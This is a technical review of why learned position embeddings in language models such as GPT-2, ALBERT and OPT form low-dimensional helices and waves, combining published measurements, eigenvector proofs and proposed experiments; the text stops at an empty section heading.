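In published measurements, the learned position tables of language models are consistently low-dimensional. Waves are common but not universal, and a clean three-dimensional helix has turned up only in GPT-2 and models built like it. Descriptions often combine these three properties, but they can occur separately. ALBERT's table is low-dimensional and wave-like, but its rotations fill about ten dimensions, so it doesn't form a three-dimensional helix. A table whose rows lay along a gentle arc would be low-dimensional without any waves.

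The table below lists the main comparisons. "Periodic" means that the average cosine similarity between position embeddings falls and rises again more than once as the distance between positions grows.

| Model | Size | Training data | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Small, medium, large | Web pages | Clear helix; periodic | Yedidia; Luo and Love |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | XL | Web pages | Weak helix; periodic | Yedidia; Luo and Love |
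| GPT-2 (Stanford) | Five models | Web pages | Shakier helix, more loops | Yedidia |
| Attention-only model | Two layers | – | Helix; inner products oscillate | *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* |
| CodeParrot | 110M | Python code | Periodic, unlike GPT-2 in detail | Luo and Love |
| CodeParrot | 1.5B | Python code | A different pattern again | Luo and Love |
| Galactica | 125M, 1.3B | Academic papers | Periodic | Luo and Love |
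| Galactica | 6.7B | Academic papers | Close to a simple decline | Luo and Love |
| OPT | 350M | General text | Periodic, like GPT-2 | Luo and Love |
| OPT | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B | General text | Not periodic | Luo and Love |
| GPT-2 architecture | 124M | Neuroscience articles | One weak swing | Luo and Love |
| ALBERT | Eight models | Books, Wikipedia | About ten dimensions in most sizes; paired waves | Wennberg and Henter |
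| BERT | Four models | Books, Wikipedia | Low-dimensional; no repeated peaks | Wennberg and Henter; Wang and Chen |
| Addition model | Four layers | Sums | Broken, not smooth | *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* |

The position embeddings of GPT-2 and BERT fit into a similar number of dimensions, but GPT-2 concentrates its variance in very few of them and BERT spreads it out, so how alike the two models look depends on the measure. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* averages each model's input vectors over thousands of texts, which leaves little except the vectors for the first 512 positions. Counting the singular values that stand out from noise gives an estimated rank of 15 for both models. The stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value,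 is 2.1 for GPT-2 and 9.2 for BERT. A straight line has a stable rank of 1 and a circle has 2. There seem to be no published ranks for OPT, Galactica and CodeParrot, only similarities.

### GPT-2 models from OpenAI and Stanford

The closest comparison covers nine models with the GPT-2 architecture, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford. Yedidia plotted the leading principal components of their position embeddings, and eight of the nine models show a clear helix. The exception is GPT-2 XL, the largest of the four OpenAI models, whose curve only slightly resembles a helix.

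Luo and Love nevertheless found strong periodic similarity in every size of GPT-2, including XL. The two results are compatible if XL's table contains several rotations of similar radius. With two such rotations, PCA would find four components of nearly equal variance, and a plot of three of them would show one complete rotation and half of the other, or a mixture. The similarities would still rise and fall because they depend on all the components. The variances and frequencies of XL's components would show whether this explanation is correct, but nobody seems to have published them.

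The Stanford curves are less smooth than OpenAI's and make more loops, and three components explain less of their variance. Removing the first hundred rows makes OpenAI's curves much more regular but hardly changes Stanford's, so the GPT-2 architecture does not necessarily produce the irregular start seen in OpenAI's curves.

The university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) trained five small and five medium models for 400,000 steps each on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Models of the same size differ in their random seed, which determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. If the Stanford models share a trait that OpenAI's models lack, it probably comes from the training setup rather than chance.

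The training text is one possible cause, since OpenAI used its own private collection of web pages. The Stanford team also changed the attention calculation after some early runs crashed because attention values became too large for 16-bit numbers. They switched that step to 32-bit precision and divided the values in each layer by the layer's number. The first layer's divisor is 1, so apart from rounding, the changes don't affect how that layer uses the position table. They could still have affected the table indirectly, through the training of later layers. Stanford CRFM also warned that some finished runs might have "structural flaws", because their logs showed signs of numerical instability. Such instability might explain the shakiness, though it would not obviously add loops.

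The extra loops also make it less likely that the Stanford curves are smooth noise that PCA has turned into a coil. Counting the loops in each of the five models would make this argument more precise.

The evidence for a helix in the two-layer attention-only model is less direct. *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* identifies it from a plot of two principal components, which can't rule out every other looping curve. The oscillating inner products between the model's position embeddings independently support the finding. Position 0 is an outlier here too, because its inner products with nearby positions are negative, whereas those between other neighbouring positions are positive.

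### Larger models have less compact tables

ALBERT allows the cleanest test of the effect of model size, because the position embedding tables of all its models have the same shape, 512 rows by 128 columns. The figures below, from Wennberg and Henter, show the share of variance in the leading principal components for both published versions of ALBERT.

| Components | Base | Large | XLarge | XXLarge |
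|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, top 3 | 50% | 45% | 34% | 27% |
| Version 1, top 10 | 99% | 95% | 88% | 68% |
| Version 2, top 3 | 44% | 40% | 31% | 29% |
| Version 2, top 10 | 100% | 96% | 89% | 72% |

The share of variance in the top ten components falls with each increase in model size in both versions. The position tables are all the same size, so something about the rest of the model must lead training to spread position information more widely. The remaining variance could be further waves or noise, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which. In the plots for version 2, components 11 to 14 are nearly flat in every size except XXLarge.

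BERT only partly follows the trend. The share of the top ten components falls from base to large in the uncased models but stays almost the same in the cased ones. Two sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

Size has a less regular effect on periodicity. Galactica fits the idea that larger models lose the periodic pattern. Its 125M and 1.3B models have periodic similarities, while the similarities in its 6.7B model come close to a simple decline with distance. *Galactica* (2022), the paper that introduced these models, gives a context window of 2,048 tokens for all sizes, so the number of position embeddings cannot explain the difference. The similarity curve of CodeParrot, a GPT-2-style model for programming code, also changes with size. The 1.5B model's curve resembles neither that of the 110M model nor that of GPT-2 XL, which is about as large as the 1.5B model.

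OPT's 350M model has a periodic curve much like GPT-2's, but the smaller 125M model does not, and neither do the 1.3B, 2.7B and 6.7B models. If increasing size alone removed the periodicity, the 125M model should have it too. OPT-350M must therefore differ from its neighbours in something other than size, perhaps a detail of its design or training run.

These curves are less certain at long distances. A table of N rows has N − d pairs of positions at distance d, so GPT-2's average covers 1,014 pairs at a distance of 10 tokens but only 24 at 1,000. Each of those 24 pairs includes one of the first rows, which in OpenAI's models depart from the coil. Peaks at moderate distances are therefore better evidence of a regular wave than peaks near the end of the curve.

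### What the training data change

The waves recur across these models, but their frequencies vary. Luo and Love found that the peaks and troughs do not line up across model sizes and architectures. If the waves copied a rhythm in the text, such as the typical length of a sentence or paragraph, models trained on the same text should have peaks at the same distances. Luo and Love conclude that the oscillations are unlikely to represent the hierarchical structure of text. A different kind of measurement on ALBERT supports this conclusion, since the frequencies of its waves change from one size to the next.

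Luo and Love think that training data shape the details, because CodeParrot's 110M model has different waves from GPT-2's 124M model. But CodeParrot also comes from a separate training run by different developers. The Stanford models show that a new run can change the number of loops even when the training text is still a broad collection of web pages. The difference between CodeParrot and GPT-2 could therefore come from the Python code or from ordinary variation between training setups. Measuring the spacing of the peaks in Stanford's differently seeded models would show how much it varies by chance, but no such measurement appears to have been published.

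The models trained on neuroscience articles are closer to a controlled experiment because they share the architecture of GPT-2 small. Luo and Love compare three versions, which read the text forwards, backwards or in a permuted order. As the previous section described, the similarity between positions in these tables makes only a single weak swing, so this architecture does not guarantee strong, repeated waves.

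The permuted version is the most informative of the three because permuting a text separates words that normally stand together. If its table still has the weak decline, the decline cannot depend on ordinary grammar. All three versions share the causal mask and the task of predicting the next token, and either could make the embeddings of nearby positions similar. Luo and Love describe the pattern in the three tables jointly and don't measure how much they differ, so the tables still need a closer comparison.

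A model trained on arithmetic departs furthest from the usual pattern. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Song and Zhong trained a small GPT-2-style transformer with four layers on sums of the form "a+b=c", written digit by digit. The numbers had 5 to 10 digits, and the longest string had 33 characters. The model reached more than 99% accuracy on new sums of the same kind. Song and Zhong averaged over many inputs to obtain its position-dependent vectors, and the Gram matrix of these vectors has many discontinuities. The matrix's ten lowest frequencies account for only about 50% of the total, compared with more than 99% in GPT-2.

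The two percentages are not directly comparable, because ten frequencies are a large part of a table with 33 positions. If all positions had unrelated, perpendicular vectors, the ten lowest frequencies would account for 30% of the total with 33 positions, but only 2% with the 512 positions used for GPT-2. The addition model's percentage is not far above its baseline, while GPT-2's is far above its own.

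The breaks most likely come from the training data, not the model's small size. Song and Zhong also trained a six-layer model on Shakespeare, again character by character. Even when they measured it on Wikipedia text, which is unlike its training data, the ten lowest frequencies accounted for 84%, compared with the 8% that unrelated vectors would give with 128 positions. The two models also differ in depth, width and input length, however. The data could matter because little distinguishes position 500 from position 501 in ordinary text, while neighbouring characters in a sum can have quite different functions, such as the last digit of one number and the plus sign after it.

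Song and Zhong suggest that the lack of smoothness hinders arithmetic. Their model did poorly on sums shorter than those it had seen in training, with an accuracy of 33% for one-digit numbers and 8% to 11% for numbers of two to four digits. A second version with rotary embeddings had similar breaks in its position-dependent vectors and accuracies between 13% and 39%, so the breaks are not limited to learned tables. It is unclear whether they cause the failures, because both versions also trained on a narrow range of lengths, which could explain the low accuracy. Training a model with smooth position vectors on the same data would be a fairer test.

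### Whether strong oscillations are a training artefact

Luo and Love call the oscillations in GPT-2 and OPT-350M exaggerated and worry that they may be artefacts of training or "degenerative solutions", meaning poor arrangements where training got stuck. They prefer the position embeddings of Galactica-6.7B, the smallest OPT model and the larger OPT models, in which the similarity between positions mostly declines with distance.

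The worry that the oscillations may be an artefact is based mainly on the inconsistency of the strong pattern. Models with the same architecture or the same training text can have it or lack it, so it does not seem necessary for a working language model. But it appears in all of OpenAI's GPT-2 models, and the Stanford models, which started from different random weights, also form coils. If the oscillations are an artefact, the training procedure must produce them fairly reliably.

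The judgement that a decline is better rests on the assumption that nearby words matter more than distant ones. Luo and Love themselves cite researchers who consider this assumption outdated for modern language models. The similarity between two rows also does not determine how much attention passes between them, because the query and key matrices can strengthen one wave and suppress another. A table with strong oscillations could still support attention that declines smoothly with distance.

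A test of whether the waves are useful would have to measure the model's predictions, for example by weakening the waves in OPT-350M's table, or replacing the table with a non-periodic one and retraining the model briefly, and checking whether the loss rises. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) examines eleven published models with learned tables. In its initial experiments on learning from examples in the prompt, GPT-2 behaved similarly to the OPT models, which is a slight hint that the differences between their tables matter little in use. The experiments did not compare the shapes of the tables, so the question remains open.

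### How the table changes during training

Few published accounts describe how the table develops during training. *What do learned positional embeddings look like?* (Halvdansson, 2025) describes training an 89-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, and taking snapshots of its 256-row table over two passes through the data. The entries began as noise and grew larger, neighbouring rows became alike, and the similarity then extended to more distant rows. The columns remained much rougher than those of the fixed sinusoidal encoding. The snapshots show the table becoming smoother, but they do not show when or whether the curve begins to turn, because a mean-reverting random walk has the same kind of local similarity.

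The Stanford models would allow a better study of how the coil forms, because Stanford CRFM saved 610 checkpoints (copies of the weights at successive stages of training) for each model. Its *Download Models* explains how to fetch individual checkpoints, such as step 300,000 of a small model. Nobody appears to have used them for this purpose.

Vision transformers, which split an image into small patches, also learn position tables, but Wennberg and Henter describe the structure of these tables as underexplored and leave it to future work. The patches form a two-dimensional grid, so a table that reflected the distances between them would need to vary along two directions, and a single helix would be unlikely.

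### Models without a learned position table

Some apparent counterexamples come from models that have no position table. In one set of plots, three dimensions capture nearly everything in GPT-2's table, whereas Pythia 14M and Mistral 7B seem to use all their dimensions. Pythia (a family of research models from EleutherAI) and Mistral both use rotary embeddings instead of a position table, so their plots must show some other matrix and are not evidence that low dimension is peculiar to GPT-2. If that matrix contains the token embeddings, a wide spread is expected.

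*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* finds smooth, often spiral curves in the averaged internal vectors of BLOOM and Llama 2. Neither model adds position vectors to its input, so its layers must create the curve. A spiral in a model's internal vectors therefore does not by itself show that the model learned helical position embeddings.

Song and Zhong divide the largest singular value of the position-dependent part of the vectors by the largest singular value of all the centred vectors. At the input, this ratio is practically 1 for GPT-2, about 0.01 for BLOOM and 0.03 to 0.04 for Llama 2. After one layer, it rises to 0.12 to 0.15 for BLOOM and 0.06 to 0.22 for Llama 2, depending on the text. BLOOM's position-dependent vectors stay smooth even when the input is random tokens, so its layers can produce them without meaningful text.

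The curves in these models also have different proportions from GPT-2's. Throughout Llama 2's middle layers, the stable rank of the position-dependent vectors is close to 1, so one direction accounts for almost all of their squared length. GPT-2's value is about 1.9 in most layers. Any spiral in Llama 2 is therefore small compared with the variation along that one direction, which could come from a steady drift or a few outlying positions.

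Ning and colleagues plotted averaged vectors from the middle layers of LLaMA-7B and saw no helix. The early positions form a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later ones, and this pattern disappears in the later principal components. They caution that rotary embeddings may not be the cause, because the contributions of attention heads could change less as the number of earlier tokens grows. If a head averages evenly over all earlier tokens, the tenth token changes the average by about a tenth and the thousandth by about a thousandth. This would produce a similar tail and cloud even if the model didn't encode position.

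Lu and Guo's "double helix" paper also concerns internal vectors, in a model that received fixed sinusoids instead of a learned table. They trained a small translation model on about 52,000 Portuguese-English sentence pairs, with 128-entry vectors and four layers each in the encoder and decoder. They then averaged the encoder's output at each position over 1,000 sentences and found a helix that lay mainly in three dimensions. A second helix appeared in the second layer of the decoder. The title refers to these two separate curves, not to intertwined strands like those of DNA.

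Lu and Guo's comparison with the input is more relevant to learned tables. The first 80 vectors of the sinusoidal formula trace an arch in a plot of two principal components, and their variance is spread over many components. After the encoder, three components dominate, so training compressed the position information into fewer dimensions. Two curves from a single translation model are too little evidence for Lu and Guo's view that the helix is a basic feature of the transformer architecture. The later decoder layers do not support it either, because the average path there becomes an arch again.

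## Why training might produce waves rather than a straight line

Training runs at OpenAI, Google and Stanford all produced position tables that contain waves, although a straight line would also give every position its own vector. The leading explanation is that a model benefits from treating equal distances alike, because how two words relate depends mostly on how far apart they are. The similarity between its position vectors would then come to depend on distance. The principal components of any table with this property are at least approximately sines and cosines. If the similarity also changes smoothly with distance, a few slow waves account for most of the variation in the table.

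Most of the doubt concerns the claims about language and training, which are empirical. The claims about sines, cosines and slow waves are theorems under suitable assumptions.

### Language rewards distance more than absolute position

An adjective usually comes a word or two before its noun, whether the phrase begins at position 40 or position 900. If developers cut training passages out of longer texts at arbitrary points, a phrase is equally likely to appear anywhere in the input. The position number is then almost useless for predicting the next word, while a rule such as "look one token back" works everywhere.

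The beginning of the input is an exception. BERT's inputs always start with the same special token. In GPT-2, the causal mask lets position 5 attend to only five earlier tokens and position 900 to 900, so the same rule can't work quite the same way at both. GPT-2's curve is irregular over its first hundred rows, which fits this exception but does not prove that it is the cause. The premise is also limited to ordinary text, because absolute position matters throughout some other data, such as the sums that Song and Zhong used to train their small addition model.

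### Distance-dependent scores do not require distance-dependent similarity

The first-layer attention score contains the term pᵢᵀM pⱼ. Language gives a model a reason to make this term depend on i − j. The Gram matrix contains pᵢ · pⱼ, without the matrix M, and nothing in the loss acts on that product directly. For any invertible matrix A, the replacements

p → Ap and M → (A⁻¹)ᵀ M A⁻¹

leave every position-to-position score unchanged. They could stretch a circle of position vectors into a long ellipse, on which the inner product of two neighbours depends on where they are. The argument therefore needs an extra reason for training to prefer the circle. The published tables do come close to distance-dependent similarity, but that observation doesn't identify the cause.

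A model whose position embeddings lie on a straight line could still have a form of relative attention, because its attention scores can depend only on distance even when the similarities between embeddings do not. If position t has the coordinates (t, 1), the inner product of positions i and j is ij + 1, which depends on absolute position. A suitable matrix M turns the same coordinates into the score j − i, which depends only on distance and is higher for more recent tokens.

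However, a line cannot support every useful rule. For a fixed i, any score computed from the coordinates (t, 1) is a straight-line function of j, so it is highest at one end of the permitted range. A head could favour the current token or the first token, but it could not single out the token just before the current one. (LayerNorm, left aside here, changes this slightly.)

Bending the line into a parabola, with coordinates (t, t², 1), solves the problem in principle, because the head can then compute the score −(i − j − k)², which peaks exactly k tokens back. But over 1,024 positions this score varies by about a million, while the target and its neighbour differ by only 1. With a rotation, the score is cos ω(i − j − k) instead. If the rotation makes five turns over the table, the target and its neighbour differ by 0.00047 out of a range of 2, which is about 250 times the parabola's contrast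 relative to its range. But the peak repeats every 205 tokens, so the head needs a second, slower wave to exclude the false matches. Looking a fixed distance back is therefore a direct reason for a table to curve, and it does not depend on the inner products in the Gram matrix.

### Sines and cosines on a closed ring

The mathematical step is easiest to prove if the N positions form a ring, with the last next to the first. Let c(d) be the similarity of two positions d steps apart. It is the same in both directions, so c(−d) = c(d), and it repeats every N steps. The Gram matrix has the entry c(s − t) for positions s and t. Its eigenvectors, the vectors that it only rescales, give the positions' scores on the principal components.

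Take the wave vₜ = cos ωt, where ω = 2πk/N and k is a whole number. Multiplying it by row s of the matrix and writing d for s − t gives

Σₜ c(s − t) cos ωt = Σ_d c(d) cos ω(s − d)

= cos ωs · Σ_d c(d) cos ωd + sin ωs · Σ_d c(d) sin ωd

The last sum is zero, because the terms for d and −d cancel. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

λₖ = Σ_d c(d) cos(2πkd/N)

The cosine is therefore an eigenvector, and the same steps show that sin ωt is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue λₖ. Together they form a circle that the positions go around k times, with a squared radius proportional to λₖ. Only the constant wave (k = 0) and, for even N, the wave that changes sign at every step (k = N/2) have no matching sine wave.

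The formula matches the PCA result for the four-row toy table from the first section. The first row of the table's Gram matrix is 5, −1, −3, −1, so λ₁ = 5 + 3 = 8 and λ₂ = 5 + 1 − 3 + 1 = 4. PCA gave spreads of 8, 8 and 4, where 8 appears twice because frequency 1 has both a cosine and a sine.

The proof holds for any c, so the ring guarantees rotations, and the similarities determine their radii. But assuming a ring also rules out a straight line, because the last position has to lie beside the first, so comparing waves with a line requires a sequence with two ends.

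### What changes when the sequence has ends

In a table with ends, the Gram matrix can still be constant along each diagonal, but the substitution in the proof fails because the sums over d no longer cover the same distances from every position. For example, all the other positions lie ahead of position 0, while they lie on both sides of position 500. The eigenvectors usually remain wave-like, but their frequencies shift and their eigenvalues no longer come in exactly equal pairs.

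Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, solve one such case exactly. Their subject is words, but the mathematics applies to any evenly spaced sequence. They let the coordinate x run from −1 to 1 and assume that similarity falls exponentially with distance, as exp(−|x − x′|/σ). In the limit of many points, the components alternate between sines and cosines around the middle, with amplitudes

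aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²))

The frequencies kₙ, in radians per unit of x, are the positive solutions of tan k = −σk for the sines and tan k = k / (1 + σ(1 + σ)k²) for the cosines. On a ring, the amplitude formula is the same, but kₙ = πn and every frequency has both a sine and a cosine. The table below gives values for both cases at σ = 0.5, where similarity falls to about 37% over a quarter of the sequence.

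| Component | Ring: turns | Ring: share of variance | With ends: turns | With ends: share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27% | 0.73 | 35% |
| 2 | 1 | 27% | 1.11 | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 9% | 1.62 | 11% |
| 4 | 2 | 9% | 2.06 | 7% |

When a sequence has a start and an end, no two components share a frequency or a variance, so no pair forms a true rotation. Together, the components form a rippled open curve. The first rises through most of the sequence, somewhat like a straight line, and the later ones add bends.

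A mean-reverting random walk has the same exponentially decaying similarity and therefore the same components. In this form, the explanation implies that the table should look like smooth noise in PCA. It cannot explain the well-matched pairs in ALBERT's table, which belong to waves that make many turns.

Other similarities preserve the pairs better. If c(d) is a single cosine, cos ωd, the Gram matrix has just two nonzero eigenvalues:

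(N ± sin Nω / sin ω) / 2

Over a finite table, the sine and cosine parts of a wave can have unequal sums of squares. For a wave with 5.25 turns over 1,024 positions, measured from the middle of the table, the larger sum exceeds the smaller by 6%. With 0.75 turns, the difference is 54%. The ends of the table hardly affect fast rotations, but slow ones can lose their circular form.

### Smooth similarity needs few waves

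On a ring, λₖ is the strength of frequency k in the similarity curve c(d). A smooth curve has only weak high frequencies, so λₖ falls quickly as k increases, and a few slow rotations account for most of the variance.

*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* proves a related theorem that requires neither a ring nor distance-dependent similarity. It concerns a model's average internal vectors at T positions, after subtraction of their overall mean. Let G be their Gram matrix. Reflecting G across its edges gives a larger matrix, G̃, with 2T rows and columns and no jump where the copies meet. The roughness of G̃ is measured by

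[Δ⁽¹⁾G̃]ₜ,ₜ′ = T² (G̃ₜ,ₜ′ − G̃ₜ₋₁,ₜ′ − G̃ₜ,ₜ′₋₁ + G̃ₜ₋₁,ₜ′₋₁)

Repeating this operation m times gives Δ⁽ᵐ⁾G̃. Let the columns of F be the k slowest cosine waves, cos(π(s − 1)(t − ½)/T) for s from 1 to k. Then there is a k × k matrix B such that

(1/T) ‖G − FB(FB)ᵀ‖ ≤ 6/(8k)ᵐ · max |Δ⁽ᵐ⁾G̃|

where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. (The paper's formula for the waves attaches the half-step to the frequency s, but the reflection in its proof requires it on the position t.) In words, if the similarities change gradually from one pair of positions to the next, vectors built from a few slow waves can nearly reproduce them.

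The theorem assumes that all the vectors have length 1 and add up to zero, and that the reflected matrix is smooth. It therefore assumes the smoothness that training has to produce. It also applies to curves that never rotate steadily, because any smooth curve of length-1 vectors that add up to zero meets its assumptions.

The bound is too loose to explain the measured numbers. For a perfect circle with one turn, the roughness at m = 1 is (2π)², or about 39.5, so the bound on the error is about 30/k. Using no waves gives an error of 0.5, so the bound is useless for this circle until k reaches 60. Yet the four slowest cosine waves (including the constant one) hold 99% of the circle's variance. Larger values of m don't help, because reflection puts a crease at the edges. An exponential similarity also has a crease along the main diagonal, so its roughness grows with T even at m = 1.

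GPT-2's position embeddings are therefore concentrated in their first few waves much more strongly than the theorem requires. The theorem supports the general link between smooth similarities and slow waves, but it does not imply any particular number of dimensions.

### Months, years and word statistics

Karkada and colleagues apply the eigenvector argument where it fits most directly, to word embeddings. Algorithms such as word2vec learn a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together within a short stretch of text, and Pᵢ the overall probability of word i. The matrix

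M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

is positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance predicts. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that such algorithms approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of M*, each scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.

If the value in M* for a pair of months depends only on the interval between them, the twelve months behave like the ring in the proof. The theory then predicts a circle with one turn a year, followed by a smaller pair of waves with two turns a year. In three dimensions this gives the saddle shape that researchers compare to a Pringle. A sequence of years has a beginning and an end, so the vectors for years should follow a rippled open curve with fractional numbers of turns.

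Karkada and colleagues tested these predictions on 2.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. An exponential decline with distance fit the values in M* well for months and for the years from 1700 to 2020, except for the value of a word with itself. Both the word embeddings and internal vectors from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, formed the predicted curves. The theory correctly predicted the frequencies and relative amplitudes of the waves, but usually not their absolute size. It assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative as positive ones.

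The curve is distorted where the text breaks the symmetry. For example, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers them so heavily. GPT-2's first rows might be irregular for a similar reason, since the symmetry between positions is weakest at the start of the input.

In another experiment, the researchers erased all information about which months occur together by setting every pair of months to its chance value. The months still formed a circle in the right order when the embeddings had 1,000 entries each and covered 25,000 words. Seasonal words supplied the missing information, since "ski" goes with December and "beach" with August.

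These results concern words, and extending them to position tables is an inference. Positions have no comparable co-occurrence statistics, because every full-length input contains each of GPT-2's 1,024 positions exactly once. Positions 7 and 8 therefore occur together no more often than positions 7 and 900. Distance can affect the learned vectors only through the way attention uses them. The experiment with the months makes this indirect effect more plausible, because it shows that geometry can arise from relations to other vectors.

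The training objectives also differ. In the simplest version of the word-embedding theory, training fits the inner products between word vectors directly to M*, whereas GPT-2's loss contains no target for the Gram matrix of its position vectors. When a word has separate vectors for its roles as target and context, an invertible matrix can transform one set of vectors without changing the inner products between the sets, as long as its inverse compensates in the other. Attention scores have the same ambiguity. Karkada and colleagues resolve it for word vectors by assuming that the two sets start as rotated copies of each other, which keeps their singular values equal throughout training. The corresponding result for position vectors, with their many query and key matrices, would need its own proof.

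### Other symmetries, from chords to the night sky

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory from shifts to other symmetries. A group is a collection of moves that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a sphere. If the statistics of a set of words stay the same under every move in a group, the group determines which patterns can appear in the embeddings. Shifts around a ring give sines and cosines, and rotations of a sphere give spherical harmonics, the equivalent waves on its surface.

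Their musical example shows that the leading wave need not be the slowest one available. They counted how often the 24 major and minor chords occur near each other in 371 Bach chorales. A symmetry that combines transposition with the exchange of major and minor chords captured 82% of the variation in these statistics. The leading plane predicted by the theory matched that of the chord embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. In that plane, the major chords form the circle of fifths, where each semitone step turns the vector by 150°, so neighbouring keys on a piano end up far apart.

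Symmetry produces waves, but the statistics determine which frequency dominates. If the same reasoning holds for position tables, a strong fast wave requires something in training that makes it useful to treat positions a full period apart alike. Ordinary text has no obvious counterpart to the fifth.

Storan and colleagues also examined vectors for 188 stars and constellations from seven large language models. In five of the models, the components followed the predicted order of spherical harmonics. The evidence from text is weaker. Only four of 24 astronomy books had word statistics that clearly reflected positions in the sky, and the researchers selected those four by the same test. A Wikipedia sample about 130 times as large as the four books showed almost no such relation, because the names mostly had other meanings there. The geometry thus depends on whether the text contains the symmetry,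 not just on how much text there is.

The extension does not apply exactly to a position table, because shifting every position forward by one pushes position 1,023 off the end, so the shifts of a finite sequence do not form a group. The open-ended result for exponential similarity is closer to GPT-2's situation than the more general theory is.

### Why a long line would have to curl

A separate argument for waves starts from limits on the length of position vectors. They share the residual stream with token embeddings, so very long ones would obscure the token information. Any pressure towards small weights in training would also keep them short. Yet the vectors for neighbouring positions must be far enough apart for attention heads to distinguish them.

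Curling allows a long curve to fit into a small region. If no vector can be longer than R, a straight line through the origin can extend only from −R to R, so 1,024 evenly spaced points on it are 0.002R apart. Spread over five turns of a circle of radius R, neighbouring points are 0.031R apart, about 16 times as far. The table still needs a slower wave or a drift to distinguish one turn from another.

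LayerNorm strengthens the argument, because it retains only the direction of a vector. Every point on a line through the origin has one of two opposite directions, so LayerNorm would erase everything except which side of the origin the point is on. An offset line does better. Let its points be c + st, where s is a fixed step perpendicular to the offset c and t is the position counted from the middle of the table. The direction then turns by

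θ(t) = arctan(|s|t / |c|)

from the direction of c. Even an infinitely long line covers only 180° in total, from one extreme to the other. Spread over 1,023 steps, that is at most 0.18° per step on average, and the steps shrink towards both ends.

| Arrangement of 1,024 positions | Total turning | Step in the middle | Step at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line reaching as far as its offset on each side | 90° | 0.11° | 0.06° |
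| Line reaching ten times its offset on each side | 169° | 1.12° | 0.01° |
| Circle with five turns | 1,800° | 1.76° | 1.76° |

LayerNorm turns even the offset line into an arc, so a head could in principle use it to single out the previous token. The contrast would be poor, because a score of the form cos θ falls with the square of the angle near its peak. An angular step ten times smaller therefore gives a contrast a hundred times smaller.

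In the real model, LayerNorm acts on the sum of a position vector and a token embedding, which weakens the argument. The token embedding acts as a large offset. If it is much longer than the position vector, the length of the sum hardly changes with position, so LayerNorm leaves a line of positions nearly straight and evenly spaced. The 180° limit still applies, but the main obstacle becomes the short distance between neighbours. A circle also loses some of its advantage. If the token embedding is perpendicular to the circle and as long as its radius, the angle between neighbours falls from 1.76° to 1.24°. A head can also amplify small differences by using large weights, so small steps are a disadvantage only if training penalizes large weights or noise hides the differences.

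Limited space explains why a curve bends, but not why it turns at a steady rate, since an irregular curve can also fit into a small region. The preference for distance explains the steady rate. Suppose that the same matrix carries each position vector to the next throughout the table, and that the vectors must stay within fixed bounds however far the sequence continues in either direction. The only solutions are then combinations of rotations and a constant vector. Any other solution grows without limit, either exponentially or, like a straight line, in proportion to a power of the position t. A table of 1,024 rows need not meet this condition exactly, so a slow drift remains possible, and a rotation with a slow drift is a helix. GPT-2's nearly constant vector lengths fit this account, although distance-dependent similarity alone would also imply them.

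A simpler answer is that a straight line would be the result that needs explaining. A straight line is a helix with no curvature, and it supports the same shift from any starting position. Among all the helices that training could find, a perfectly straight one would be a coincidence. This reasonably explains why the curve is not exactly straight, but not why GPT-2's table completes full turns, because a barely bent arc would be just as typical of those helices.

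### How to test the explanation

The ring proof needs no experiment, and the published Gram matrices show that distance-dependent similarity does occur. The claim that the importance of distance in language causes this similarity is untested. The addition model's broken curve is suggestive, but that model differs from GPT-2 in more than its training data.

A cleaner experiment would add a new dependency to otherwise ordinary text. For example, one could train several small GPT-2 models on passages in which many tokens repeat the token 100 places earlier. If the distances useful for prediction shape the position embeddings, embeddings 100 positions apart should become more similar, and waves with a period of 100 tokens, or 100 divided by a whole number (such as 50), should become stronger. Control models would train on text with the same number of repetitions, but only between fixed pairs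 of positions, such as 300 and 400. This should change the embeddings around those positions without changing the similarity of other positions 100 apart.

One could test the eigenvector argument by training a model without a causal mask on passages rotated by a random amount, so that text reaching the last position continues at the first. The last row of the table should then become a neighbour of the first, and the waves should come in exact pairs, each making a whole number of turns. To test the curling argument, one could start training from a table whose rows lie on a straight line, with and without LayerNorm, and record whether and when the line bends. A further set of models could keep the table straight throughout training, to measure how much this worsens predictions.

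The explanation from language accounts least well for GPT-2's strong oscillations. The influence of one word on another generally weakens with distance, so position embeddings that copied this pattern would become steadily less similar as the distance between them grew. The exponential theory therefore predicts that the slowest wave has the most variance and each faster wave has less. It doesn't explain why two positions a full period apart would be more alike than two positions half a period apart. Models without strong oscillations, including most sizes of OPT, are closer to its predictions.

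The difference may arise because some models reserve only a few dimensions for position. Such a model can use only a few waves, and at least one must be fast enough to separate neighbours. A sum of so few cosines inevitably rises again at longer distances. On this view, the oscillation is a side effect that need not disrupt attention, since each head's query and key matrices can weaken any wave that is not useful. If this is right, the position table of OPT-350M, which oscillates, should have more of its variance in its first few components than the tables of OPT-125M and OPT-1.3B, which do not. Anyone with the public weights could check this without training a model.

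## What attention heads read from the position vectors

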